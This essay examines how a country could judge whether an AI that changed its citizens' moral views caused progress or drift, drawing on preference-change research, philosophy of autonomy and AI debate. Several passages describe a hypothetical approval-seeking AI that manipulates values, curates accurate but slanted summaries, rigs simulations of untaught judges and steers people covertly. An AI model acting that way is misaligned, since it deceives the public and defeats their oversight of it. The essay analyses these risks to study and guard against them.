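In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. By Bob's natural values, showing them scores −100 and not showing them scores 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which showing them scores 100 and not showing them scores −100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob would give at each moment, showing him the theories at all three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while never showing them earns 30. An AI that maximizes this total therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

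Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with exactly the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would stop the AI in Bob's case and at least hesitate to stop it in Diana's. No formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can treat the two cases differently.

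The paper compares eight definitions of what it would be for an AI to serve someone whose values change.

| Definition | Whose values score the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | The AI gains by giving people values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | The earlier values count for nothing, so manipulation can pay off in a single step |
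| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | The AI may lock these in, or pursue them after the person has come to hate the result |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on the values they would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development as it would have been | The AI may have to do nothing |
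| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still push people away from that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the AI could bring about, each of which must rate its policy at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

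An example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the problem with initial reward. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet, and he comes to hate the life. The AI then keeps him in it because it still follows his original ambition.

For the slaveholder and the free woman, these definitions mostly give the same result as the first table. An AI that maximises final reward teaches both of them, and so does one that maximises real-time reward, given enough time. An AI that uses initial reward, myopic reward, constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD teaches neither. Natural shifts reward also rules out both lessons if neither person would have changed without the AI. Only privileged reward can distinguish the two cases, and somebody must first pick the values that condemn slavery.

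ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and they describe its main condition as a generalisation of Pettigrew's rule. An AI that followed it could still teach, but only where people would accept the teaching under every set of values the AI could bring about. In the wild-animal country, this would give one veto to the adults who opposed redesign in the first year, and others to stranger people the AI could have produced but who will never exist. A more persuasive AI could produce more kinds of people, so it would face more vetoes.

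The examples are tiny, and they show that each definition can go wrong but not how often. The model also needs a "do nothing" option as a baseline. A phone assistant roughly has one, but it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for an AI that already runs the schools.

Carroll and colleagues think that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

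### How steady the earlier judgement is

Applying a rule based on the earlier self's approval requires knowing what the earlier self thought. This is hard to establish because moral judgements shift a good deal even when nobody is trying to change them.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

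When people repeated the same comparison between patients, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less consistent when they had to trade several considerations against each other, as people redesigning ecosystems often must.

If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will disagree 18% of the time, even if they haven't changed their mind. If they depart from it 20% of the time, the two answers will disagree 32% of the time. A country that wants to know what people thought before the AI arrived should therefore ask them several times.

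Some of the movement did not look random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each detail. Each person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 147 people who were steady in both their answers and their models tended to rely increasingly on whichever detail they cared about most. Another 153, who were unsteady in both, used many details throughout and kept changing the weights.

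Keswani and colleagues can't tell from choices alone whether the first group was getting tired or working out what mattered. An AI that serves these people should probably go by their early answers if they were getting tired, and by their later ones if they were reflecting. The researchers conclude that future studies need to collect people's reasons as well.

This kind of noise can't explain the wild-animal case. If 15% of adults favour redesign and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a poll would find 22% in favour, far below 85%. The study also lasted days rather than decades and asked laypeople about invented patients. It gives us reason to distrust any one person's "before" answer, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the country changed.

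### Endorsing a value and its history

The scores in the first table don't measure how a person came by the new values or what they think of having them. Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy addresses the second question. People have desires about which of their desires should move them. A hunter, for example, may feel pity for a deer and wish that he didn't. In Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully someone's own when they wholeheartedly want it to be the one they act on. If an AI put a drug in the water that made everyone pity prey, some people would experience the pity as foreign to them, and their pity would fail this test.

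*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls such desires about desires "meta-preferences". One of its examples is a person with racist instincts who wishes not to have them. Before the change, such a person would welcome a teacher who weakened those instincts, so some moral progress can win approval both before and after. The slaveholder has no such wish, because he thinks his attitudes are fine.

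The usual objection is that an influence strong enough to change someone's desires may also change what they think of those desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes how this leads to a regress. If someone's judgement of their desires might be tainted too, a further judgement has to approve it, and that one might also be tainted. Most of the 85% are proud of caring about wild animals and wish they had started sooner, but they would be just as proud if the AI had misled them.

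John Christman tries to stop the regress by looking at the person's past. His *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the point that nobody is self-made, so having got our values from a teacher can't be a defect in itself. Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012) explains that Christman takes over Frankfurt's approach and adds how someone acquired a desire. People are autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance mustn't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection has to be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) extends the account from desires to values and character traits.

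In practice we would tell people how their values came about and see whether they reject those values. Elsa, whose cult used drugs to make her love jazz, might be appalled. The free woman might be too, if the AI had used similar methods on her. The slaveholder who changed his mind after listening to people who had escaped would probably stand by what he learned. So we can use this condition to distinguish two stories that we couldn't tell apart with the table.

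But it separates them by method. Suppose instead that the AI taught the woman through years of sincere, friendly but mistaken argument, and she looks back and sees nothing to object to. Christman's account can allow this, because it explains what makes values a person's own, and people can autonomously hold terrible values. But it is more of a problem for a country that wants to know whether its AI was right.

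Approval is also hard to use as a test with children. A six-year-old who watches the AI's film about a fawn has few settled values to resist it with. We can ask whether she would have resisted the film if she had noticed how it was affecting her, but a child able to notice that would be rather different from her. If we ask her at thirty, she will answer with values that the film helped to form.

### Wishes about how one may be changed

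People also have wishes about how others may change them, and may object to the method even when they welcome the result. Someone may be happy for a friend to argue them out of eating meat but furious if the friend hides the meat. Franklin and colleagues call wishes about method "preference-change preferences" and distinguish them from wishes about which values to end up with.

Carroll and colleagues' model can express such wishes only indirectly. It scores the AI's actions by each set of values, but doesn't directly score the change from one set to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that adding such scores might help to represent which influences are legitimate.

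*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should tell them and ask for their consent first, much as a film classification warns viewers before the film starts. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that forbade all changes of taste would prevent this one, even though he wants it.

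The wild-animal country could use this idea in its first year, before the lessons begin, by asking opponents of redesign whether they would accept it if open debate persuaded their grandchildren, and whether they would accept it if the AI persuaded their grandchildren by showing them only one side. An opponent might well say yes to the first question and no to the second. We learn more from these answers than from the earlier self's score for the outcome, because people can dislike where an argument may lead and still agree to be bound by it.

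Some earlier selves would reject every method of moral teaching. A slaveholder, for example, may object to anyone discussing slavery with him or his children. If the country respects that wish, he keeps his slaves. If it overrides the wish on the grounds that no reasonable person would refuse to listen, his approval no longer decides which methods are acceptable.

### Approval with full knowledge

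A defender of approval can reply that approval should count only when people know exactly how the AI changed them. This test is stricter than asking whether they are content, and it would expose some drift. Someone who came to favour redesign after hearing a one-sided selection of true considerations may well withdraw their approval when they learn how much the AI left out, or at least ask to hear the rest.

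Full knowledge helps less if the AI is honestly mistaken. Suppose it publishes every lesson, its reasons for choosing each one, and the arguments it left out because it thought them confused. People who share its view of those arguments will approve, whether or not the view is right.

Parents might object if they found out that an approval-seeking AI had kept the film about the fawn because children who saw it stopped arguing. But they would have to find out from the AI, which keeps the country's records, writes its history textbooks and answers people who ask how the country came to think as it does. Nobody could read every lesson given to millions of children over thirty years, so everyone depends on a summary. An accurate summary could open with the patient answers to children's questions and put the rejected versions of the film in an appendix. The AI could test several accurate summaries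 and keep the one that leaves the most people content.

Giving the records to an independent archive would make it harder to hide the facts, but people would still have to judge them. Someone who reads that the AI stopped showing wolves raising their pups because the footage "distracted from the suffering" may find that sensible, having learned at school that suffering is what matters in a forest. Ashton and Franklin admit a version of this problem even for recommender systems. A system that has to respect people's meta-preferences could change those first, and then alter their other preferences with their full consent. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy that would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but the AI in this country has had thirty years to change them.

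What people wrote down in the first year is safer to rely on, because the AI hadn't yet taught them anything. Those statements could still be used to check the AI's methods in the thirtieth year, but only the kinds of method people had thought to mention.

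## Approval by people the AI has not taught

The country could look for more evidence that the AI had no part in shaping, like the statements from the first year. People are *exposed* if the AI has had the chance to influence their views, directly or through parents, teachers and friends, and *unexposed* if it hasn't. After thirty years nearly everyone in the wild-animal country is exposed, so a poll there partly measures how well the lessons worked. If unexposed people hear what the country now believes and agree with it, it can't be because the AI brought them up to agree.

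Asking people the AI has not taught whether they approve should help with both an honestly mistaken AI and one that seeks approval. The first can pass on its error only to people it reaches, and the second can't try out its lessons on people who never hear from it.

The country could look for such judges in a community that lives apart from the AI, in documents from before it arrived, or in the lives people would have led without it.

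### A community that lives apart

Suppose that in the first year the country sets aside an island of 40,000 people, with human teachers, a local newspaper and no access to the AI. Thirty years later a delegation arrives and explains that most people on the mainland now want to redesign wild ecosystems.

The island serves partly as a control group. If support there has also climbed from 15% to about 85%, mainlanders would probably have changed their minds without the AI. If support is still at 15%, the AI probably caused the change, but a good teacher would also have changed people's minds. So mainlanders also have to ask the islanders, as a jury, what they think of redesign.

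Islanders who live without AI may not be a typical jury. People who volunteer for that life are probably more attached than most to older ways of doing things, including older ways of seeing nature. If the government drafts people instead, it denies them whatever the AI does well, perhaps in medicine, to provide evidence for others. In either case, the islanders' children never agreed to it. Small communities also drift by themselves, and one forceful headmistress could shape much of an island's outlook in thirty years, so the islanders' verdict would still contain errors that didn't come from the AI.

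Keeping the AI's influence out also takes more than preventing direct contact with it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes "LLM spillover", in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, affect people who aren't using one at the time. Habits may linger from earlier use, and norms may shift as the tools become common. The paper is about volunteers in online studies, and part of what it describes is only a plausible expectation.

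The evidence about vocabulary is firmer. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined recorded speech for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". The pattern was detectable in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because speakers often read such talks from notes, the study also analysed 1,407,131 podcast episodes, and it reports a measurable influence on spoken language. Adopting a word is very different from adopting a view about wolves, and many of the speakers had presumably used ChatGPT themselves. Still, islanders who trade with the mainland, sing its songs and write to cousins there will pick up something.

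If one in fifty unexposed islanders becomes exposed each year, about 55% of the original group are still unexposed after thirty years, and if one in twenty does, about 21% are. Asking people whether they have been exposed won't help much, because they often don't notice this kind of influence.

### Standards written before the lessons

Before the schools open, citizens could write down what they think about wild animals, why they think it, and what would change their minds. These records would be sealed so that later teaching could not alter them. Scientists do something similar when they register in advance what result would count against their hypothesis.

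People's reasons for their views are probably the most useful evidence. Suppose that 85 of every 100 adults oppose redesign in the first year. Of these, 50 oppose it only because they expect it to wreck the forests, and 35 think wolves should go on living as wolves, whatever the effects. A successful trial in a fenced valley would answer the 50 without anyone having to teach them a new value. Together with the 15 who did not oppose redesign at first, they could bring support to 65% with no further explanation needed. Support on the mainland reaches 85% by the thirtieth year, so the other 20 points must come from something else, which might be moral learning or might be drift. This assumes that someone other than the AI ran the trial and counted the animals.

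Standards that use moral words are harder to apply, because the AI's teaching can change what people take those words to mean. Suppose people wrote that they would accept redesign only if it "respected the animals' nature". In the first year, most of them would have included hunting in a wolf's nature. By the thirtieth, children have learned from the AI that a wolf's nature is to feel safe and well fed. The AI has by then taught everyone who reads the standard, and they honestly conclude that redesign meets it as originally worded.

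Asking the AI what the standard requires doesn't solve this. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, discusses a similar case in the comments under *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*. He thinks even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, can't work out for people how to apply a rule they have bound themselves to. It might get the answer right, but people who adopt its reading just because it came from the AI haven't decided anything themselves.

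Old standards can also be bad. Slaveholders who wrote down what would persuade them to free anyone might have asked for proof that the harvest wouldn't suffer. Much of what abolitionists had to teach them was that this was the wrong thing to ask for.

### The lives a person could have led

In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov makes his own proposal, which requires neither an island nor an archive. He asks what it would take for people's decisions to remain their own when a superintelligence can predict people, influence them and carry out their actions for them.

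He starts by comparing people with computer programs. A program's code determines what it does, and a machine that changes the calculation partway through is no longer running that program. People are much more easily changed by outside influences, so the same girl might become a butcher or a vegan, depending on whom she meets.

But the girl does determine the whole collection of lives she might lead, which doesn't depend on whom she meets. If *i* is everything that ever influences her, then *f*(*i*) is the life that results (the notation isn't Nesov's). The function *f* pairs every possible set of influences with the life it would lead to, and it stays the same whichever influences actually reach her. An AI that controls what happens to her can choose which life she leads, but it can't change what the other lives would have been like.

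Nesov excludes any of these lives in which something rewrites her brain, because whatever the new brain decides isn't her decision. He keeps lives in worlds that contain no superintelligent AI and no "supercompetent swindlers", and perhaps also lives in which her ability to think improves in mild and unintrusive ways. Her decisions across all the lives he keeps could together serve as the ground truth for what she would legitimately decide.

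A woman who went through the AI's schools and favours redesign might have become a vet, a shepherd or a nun without the AI. If she would have come to favour redesign in most of those lives, she could have reached her present view without the AI. If she would favour it only where the AI taught it, we have some reason to suspect the teaching.

Nesov concludes that a superintelligence can't help with these decisions, since its influence would spoil their legitimacy. The exception is a life in which the person asks for help, an option that some of the lives lack. The person still has to settle any substantive question "the hard way". If redesign is right, but only a superintelligence could have found the argument for it, the woman may not discover that it is right in any of the lives that count, and in many of them she will never think about the question.

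The main criticism is that Nesov doesn't specify how to choose the lives to start from. He says that people within the legitimate lives should mostly decide for themselves which lives are legitimate and how to combine their conclusions, so that the process settles on a stable answer, but there could be several such answers. If we start with lives in which nobody spends a month in the simulation of a starving fawn, people in those lives call the month conditioning and vote to exclude any life that contains it. If we start with lives in which everyone has spent the month, they call it acquaintance with the facts and exclude lives without it. Each group approves of its own lives, and the two disagree about redesign. Nesov leaves the details open and claims only that this grounding is more robust than asking people what they want once they live among superintelligences.

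Readers of Nesov's earlier post also objected that whoever controls the context in which people decide can get them to decide anything. Nesov replies that under manipulation that strong, the original person is no longer the one deciding. To prevent this, he wants "membranes", limits on which influences may reach a person. Setting these limits requires somebody to say which influences distort people and which educate them.

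The construction also holds less fixed for younger people. If a man was fifty in the first year, we can hold his character fixed while we imagine him without the AI. For a child born in the twentieth year, we can hold fixed only her genes and a few months of infancy, and the girl we imagine growing up without the AI may have little else in common with her.

### Who runs the simulation

Nobody can poll hypothetical people, so using Nesov's standard as a test would require someone to simulate them. Nesov pictures the superintelligence imagining them. In the wild-animal country, the governing AI may be the only system able to do this, and then the judges who were meant to be free of its influence would exist only as its predictions.

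An honestly mistaken AI would base its simulations of life without the AI on its own understanding of people. It would have to decide which lives to set aside as distorted, and it might sincerely include a childhood spent among hunters. An approval-seeking AI could build several simulations and keep whichever one shows that people would have approved. In either case, nobody could check the simulation against life without the AI, because that life never took place.

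The country could partly test the simulator by hiding half of the first-year statements and checking whether it predicts them from the other half, or by comparing its predictions of what the islanders think with what they say. A simulator that failed would be useless, but passing would show only that it can predict what unexposed people say today, which is easier than predicting what they would conclude after thirty years of thinking. The country could also have foreign engineers build the simulator, if it could find some who hadn't learned from the same AI.

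A detailed enough simulation of a person might also be a person, who can suffer and whom it might be wrong to switch off. A less detailed simulation would avoid this problem but would probably be a worse guide to what someone would conclude after years of reflection.

### Judges who don't know the lesson

People whom the AI hasn't influenced are hard to find, but a worse problem is that they may be wrong because they haven't learned anything from it. If a panel were made up of free people in a slave-owning society who had never heard the case against slavery, most of them would probably vote to keep it. They would never have listened to anyone who had escaped, or had to explain what entitles one person to own another. Enslaved people in the same society would not need that lesson, so the result depends a good deal on who sits on the panel, and some of those whose interests are at stake, such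 as wild animals, can't sit on one.

Suppose that untaught judges approve 20% of cases of progress and 5% of cases of drift. These invented numbers describe people who distrust most new moral ideas and distrust bad ones more. Their approval would quadruple the odds that a change is progress, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Their refusal would lower it only to about 0.46, because they refuse most changes of both kinds. Their approval would therefore be useful evidence, but giving them a veto would block 80% of improvements.

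In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill instead relies on judges who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. He considers one pleasure better in quality than the other if all or almost all of these judges decidedly prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. He thinks a fool who prefers a fool's life does so because he knows only his own side of the question, whereas Socrates knows both.

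If we extend Mill's idea to moral views, the competent judges of redesign are the adults who once opposed it and now favour it, because they remember how they used to see forests. The islanders and the young people who grew up with the AI each know only one side.

Mill doesn't propose this extension. His judges decide which way of living is more satisfying, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". He also admits that most young people soon lose the capacity for nobler feelings if their work and company don't keep it alive, and he believes that those who drop the higher pleasures for the lower have already become incapable of the higher ones. A holdout could likewise say that the converts have lost the ability to be moved by a wolf hunting, and the converts could reply that the holdouts have never been able to see what the hunt does to the deer.

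In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to think that outsiders can't be told what they are missing. She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and family have already done it. They say it is fabulous, and that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that you can't assign a value to being a vampire beforehand, because you can only find out what it is like by becoming one.

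She finds the same structure in ordinary life. Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit that even chefs disagree about, can't choose between durian and pineapple by taste. That matters little when choosing a fruit, but it matters more when the experience will also change what the person cares about, as having a first child often does. Suppose a woman doesn't want children, but all the research predicts that she would love being a parent. If she aims to satisfy the preferences she will end up with, she has to give up who she is now to become someone she doesn't want to be.

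Villiger (2024) records replies from many philosophers. A common reply treats ignorance of an experience as ordinary uncertainty, so you estimate how likely being a vampire is to be wonderful or dreadful and then choose as usual. But most of the testimony available for that estimate comes from people who have already become vampires. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, still thinks the value of the experience is missing from the calculation.

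Paul's talk doesn't cover morality, and moral lessons only partly resemble her cases. Her vampires can't explain themselves, but someone who has come to support redesign can tell an islander that most wild animals die young, and the islander can check this. Spending a month as a starving fawn, however, may be more like becoming a vampire. The more a moral change depends on such experiences, the less an outsider can judge it.

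The country must therefore choose between judges who have been influenced by learning what the AI teaches and judges who may be rejecting those teachings without understanding them.

Philosophers have met a similar dilemma when asking what a fully informed version of a person would want. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives. David Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88, explains a solution Sobel considers, in which the judge lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

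A judge of redesign would spend thirty years in the AI's country and thirty on the island, and then remember both. Sobel doubts that this would work, because suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the procedure might drive the judge insane. The post suggests simulating several versions of the person instead, each with a different history, and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. Nobody would have to forget anything, but each member may misjudge what the others know, because none has lived all the lives. In the wild-animal case, somebody would also have to decide how many seats go to versions that the AI taught.

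Having lived a life also doesn't always make someone a better judge of it. In a comment under the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but that this is no reason to give him heroin.

### Letting part of the lesson through

The country might be able to tell outsiders enough to judge redesign without having the AI teach them. For example, the islanders could invite human intermediaries, such as a mainland teacher to explain the case for redesign and someone else to argue against it. The islanders would then hear the arguments without the AI's voice, its films or its knowledge of what persuades each listener.

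This test works best when the AI has made an honest mistake, because the islanders haven't learned to overlook the flaw in its argument. But the AI still influences the test, because the teacher knows the arguments that the AI thought worth teaching. If the AI seeks approval, these may be the ones that spread best from person to person, and they will spread on the island too. It also gets harder to find an opponent, since by the thirtieth year few people on the mainland can make the case for wolves as well as its supporters did at the start. Once the original islanders have died, the teacher will be addressing their children, whose parents have discussed the arguments at home.

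Another repair is to open the AI's schools in stages. The country divides itself into ten districts and opens the schools in a new one every three years. Before each later district joins, its people say what they think of the views that have spread in the earlier ones. If support rises in each district only after the schools open, we can be fairly sure that the schools caused it. If people who are still waiting for the schools approve of those views, that is better evidence of progress than approval from the pupils.

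The waiting districts are still exposed to the AI's teaching indirectly, though. They watch films from the districts that have joined, marry their graduates, and notice which opinions have begun to sound old-fashioned. An approval-seeking AI can also learn from each of the first nine districts what the next will accept. Each district can give only one verdict before it joins, and the last verdict comes in the twenty-eighth year. After that, there are no waiting districts to ask, even while many people who grew up without the AI are still alive.

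The last repair is to have outsiders judge only the AI's teaching method, by saying whether they would accept being taught that way. An islander doesn't need to know whether redesign is right to object to a school that never shows the other side, so ignorance of the lesson matters less. Reading thirty years of lessons about suffering would expose the panel to the teaching, so the country could instead give them the AI's lessons on another subject, or a version that uses the same techniques to argue for leaving the wolves alone.

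Researchers already study AI advice in this way. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compares the persuasive techniques five language models use in everyday conversations, where nobody asked to be persuaded, with those people on Reddit used when writing about the same topics. The people relied more on negative emotion and on the testimony of non-experts. Islanders used to arguing with each other like that might find the AI's lessons refreshingly fair and approve them because of their tone.

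They might also miss the influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Those who talked to a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books picked one 61.2% of the time. Most didn't notice any steering, and fewer than 10% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

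A panel with time to study the records might do better than these people, who were themselves being steered. It would do better still by comparing what thousands of pupils believed before and after a lesson, since a gap like the one between 22% and 61% is obvious in the totals even when no single conversation looks odd. But as with the island, a gap shows only that the lessons changed what pupils believed.

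A panel can outlast its first members by training new ones. An islander who was 30 in the first year will be 90 in the sixty-first, and by then the panel will have to recruit people born on the island, if the country has kept the island community going. If it hasn't, the panel will have to recruit on the mainland, where the AI has taught the candidates what a fair lesson looks like.

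## Survival of counter-argument

The country could also confront its citizens with the best case against what they believe, which doesn't require judges whom the AI never taught. If the 85% hear every argument against redesigning ecosystems and still favour it, that seems to be to their credit, whoever taught them.

The classic defence of this idea is in the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong about it. Since people often are wrong, they are entitled to rely on a belief only if everyone has been free to attack it and it has held up. One of his examples is Newton's physics, which people could trust as much as they did because anyone could question it. About half a century after Mill wrote, Einstein showed that Newton's physics wasn't quite right. So a belief can hold up for two centuries and still be overturned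 by an objection that nobody had thought of.

Mill also wants people to hear objections from those who believe them, because a teacher who thinks an objection is wrong tends to present it weakly. He expects that people will dispute fewer questions as knowledge grows, until hardly anyone is left to object. He would like teachers to make up for this with some device, like Socrates' dialogues, that presents the difficulties as forcefully as a real opponent would.

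### What counts as surviving

To run the test, the country first settles on a set of counter-arguments and a reply to each. People hear every counter-argument in the form its own supporters would give it. They also hear the replies, each of which must answer what the argument actually claims and be presented with no more time or skill than the argument was. A person passes if they still hold the belief some months later. The country passes if support falls by no more than an agreed amount, say from 85% to no lower than 75%.

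What a pass is worth depends mostly on who chose the set. Suppose misleading counter-arguments overturn one view in ten, whether or not the view is right. Progress then passes 90% of the time. A mistaken view should also fail if the set contains an argument that exposes the mistake (call the probability of this *q*) and people recognise that it does (probability *r*). Drift therefore passes with probability 0.9(1 − *qr*), and the test's discriminating power is

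*a*/*b* = 1/(1 − *qr*).

If *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, the ratio is about 3.6, and a pass raises the probability of progress from 0.5 to 0.78. If whoever chose the set left out most of the dangerous objections, so that *q* is 0.2, the ratio is about 1.2 and a pass raises the probability only to 0.54. Citizens might hear just as many arguments in the second case and feel just as thoroughly tested.

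### Learning to resist objections

People can also learn to resist objections without learning whether the objections are any good, which lowers *r*. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) showed that this takes little reading. The psychologist William McGuire chose four health beliefs that students rarely heard questioned, such as that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year and that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. He gave 168 students messages of about 600 words, disguised as a test of analytic thinking. Some messages attacked a belief. Others defended it, either by giving arguments in its favour or by raising and refuting two objections. The students then rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

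| What students read about a belief | Average agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| An attack | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments and refuted objections, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

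Students who had seen objections refuted hardly changed their beliefs when they read the same objections at full strength. McGuire compared this to vaccination with a weakened virus. Refutations alone gave no protection against new objections in this experiment, though he notes that they gave some in others. Refutations combined with supporting arguments gave a good deal of protection. Whether students read the defence before or after the attack made almost no difference.

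Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first experiment of this kind with 679 students at Dutch universities. The students faced strong attacks on the benefits of antibiotics and of investing in education, two to seven days after any preparatory reading. Agreement fell by 1.40 points among those who had read objections along with refutations, 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The effect was real but modest, since all three groups ended within about 0.6 points of each other. For antibiotics, reading refutations had no clear advantage over reading nothing.

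This protection didn't depend on the beliefs being true. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily following the evidence. Doctors have since stopped recommending yearly chest X-rays for healthy people, so one of the protected beliefs hasn't lasted.

The opposite worry is that people who have never had to defend a view may drop it at the first clever objection, even if it is right. McGuire's students who read only an attack lost an average of 2.5 points of agreement with beliefs as ordinary as the value of brushing their teeth. Children in the wild-animal country grow up taking redesign for granted, much as those students took toothbrushing for granted. They may abandon a true view too easily if the AI never mentions an objection, but they may keep a false one if it raises and answers objections each year. Most of us would call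 that yearly practice good teaching, and the AI could adopt it with complete sincerity.

### An AI that wants to win

Objections are more likely to be strong if whoever supplies them wants them to succeed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI for this. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. They train by playing this zero-sum game against each other many times, so each has an incentive to find flaws in the other's case. The proposal was meant for supervising AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly, but a country could use the same game to find objections to a moral view.

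Debate relies on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent has to find only one flaw, which is all the judge then has to check. Irving and colleagues compare this with results about computation. A judge with limited time who hears from one side can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) adds that, for formal problems with suitable debate rules, the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher score even with limited computing time.

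Sometimes, however, neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this "obfuscated arguments" problem with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in one part of the range from 2 to its square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the debater needn't know which. The opponent may know that the number isn't prime, because there are quick ways to show this without finding the factors. But it can't tell which claim to challenge, and if it guesses, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

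The 2025 paper proposes that the opponent assign a probability to each claim instead of having to name the false one. The first debater must then show that one of those probabilities is wrong. A debater who can't locate the false claim can't do this, so hiding an error where nobody can find it is no longer a winning strategy. This guarantee requires some assumptions, chiefly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer.

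A case for redesign could have the same structure. It might depend on forty plausible judgements, such as how a vole's fear compares with a wolf's hunger, and go wrong because of one. A holdout who is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't find the bad step would lose an ordinary debate. Under the newer rules, the holdout could give each step a 97% chance of being right, which leaves about a 30% chance that all forty are right if the steps are independent. But the rules work for prime numbers because the judge can eventually check a small enough claim by arithmetic, and nobody can check a claim about voles and wolves that way.

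### How well people judge debates

Before 2025, experiments on AI debate gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and note that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. More recent experiments are closer to the wild-animal case because the researchers chose judges who already had beliefs about the topic.

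For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then judged them again after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct side about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

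Their figures also show that when the single adviser argued against a judge's first answer, judges who had been right kept their answer in 49% of sessions and judges who had been wrong kept theirs in 25%. So true beliefs were about twice as likely as false ones to survive a counter-argument that no opponent answered, but only about half of the true beliefs survived.

In the debates, judges who started less than 40% confident kept 88% of their right answers and 39% of their wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.3. Those who started at least 70% confident kept 87% of their right answers and 67% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.3. Most of the 85% are presumably confident. If the same pattern held for them, surviving a debate would raise the probability of progress from 0.5 to about 0.57.

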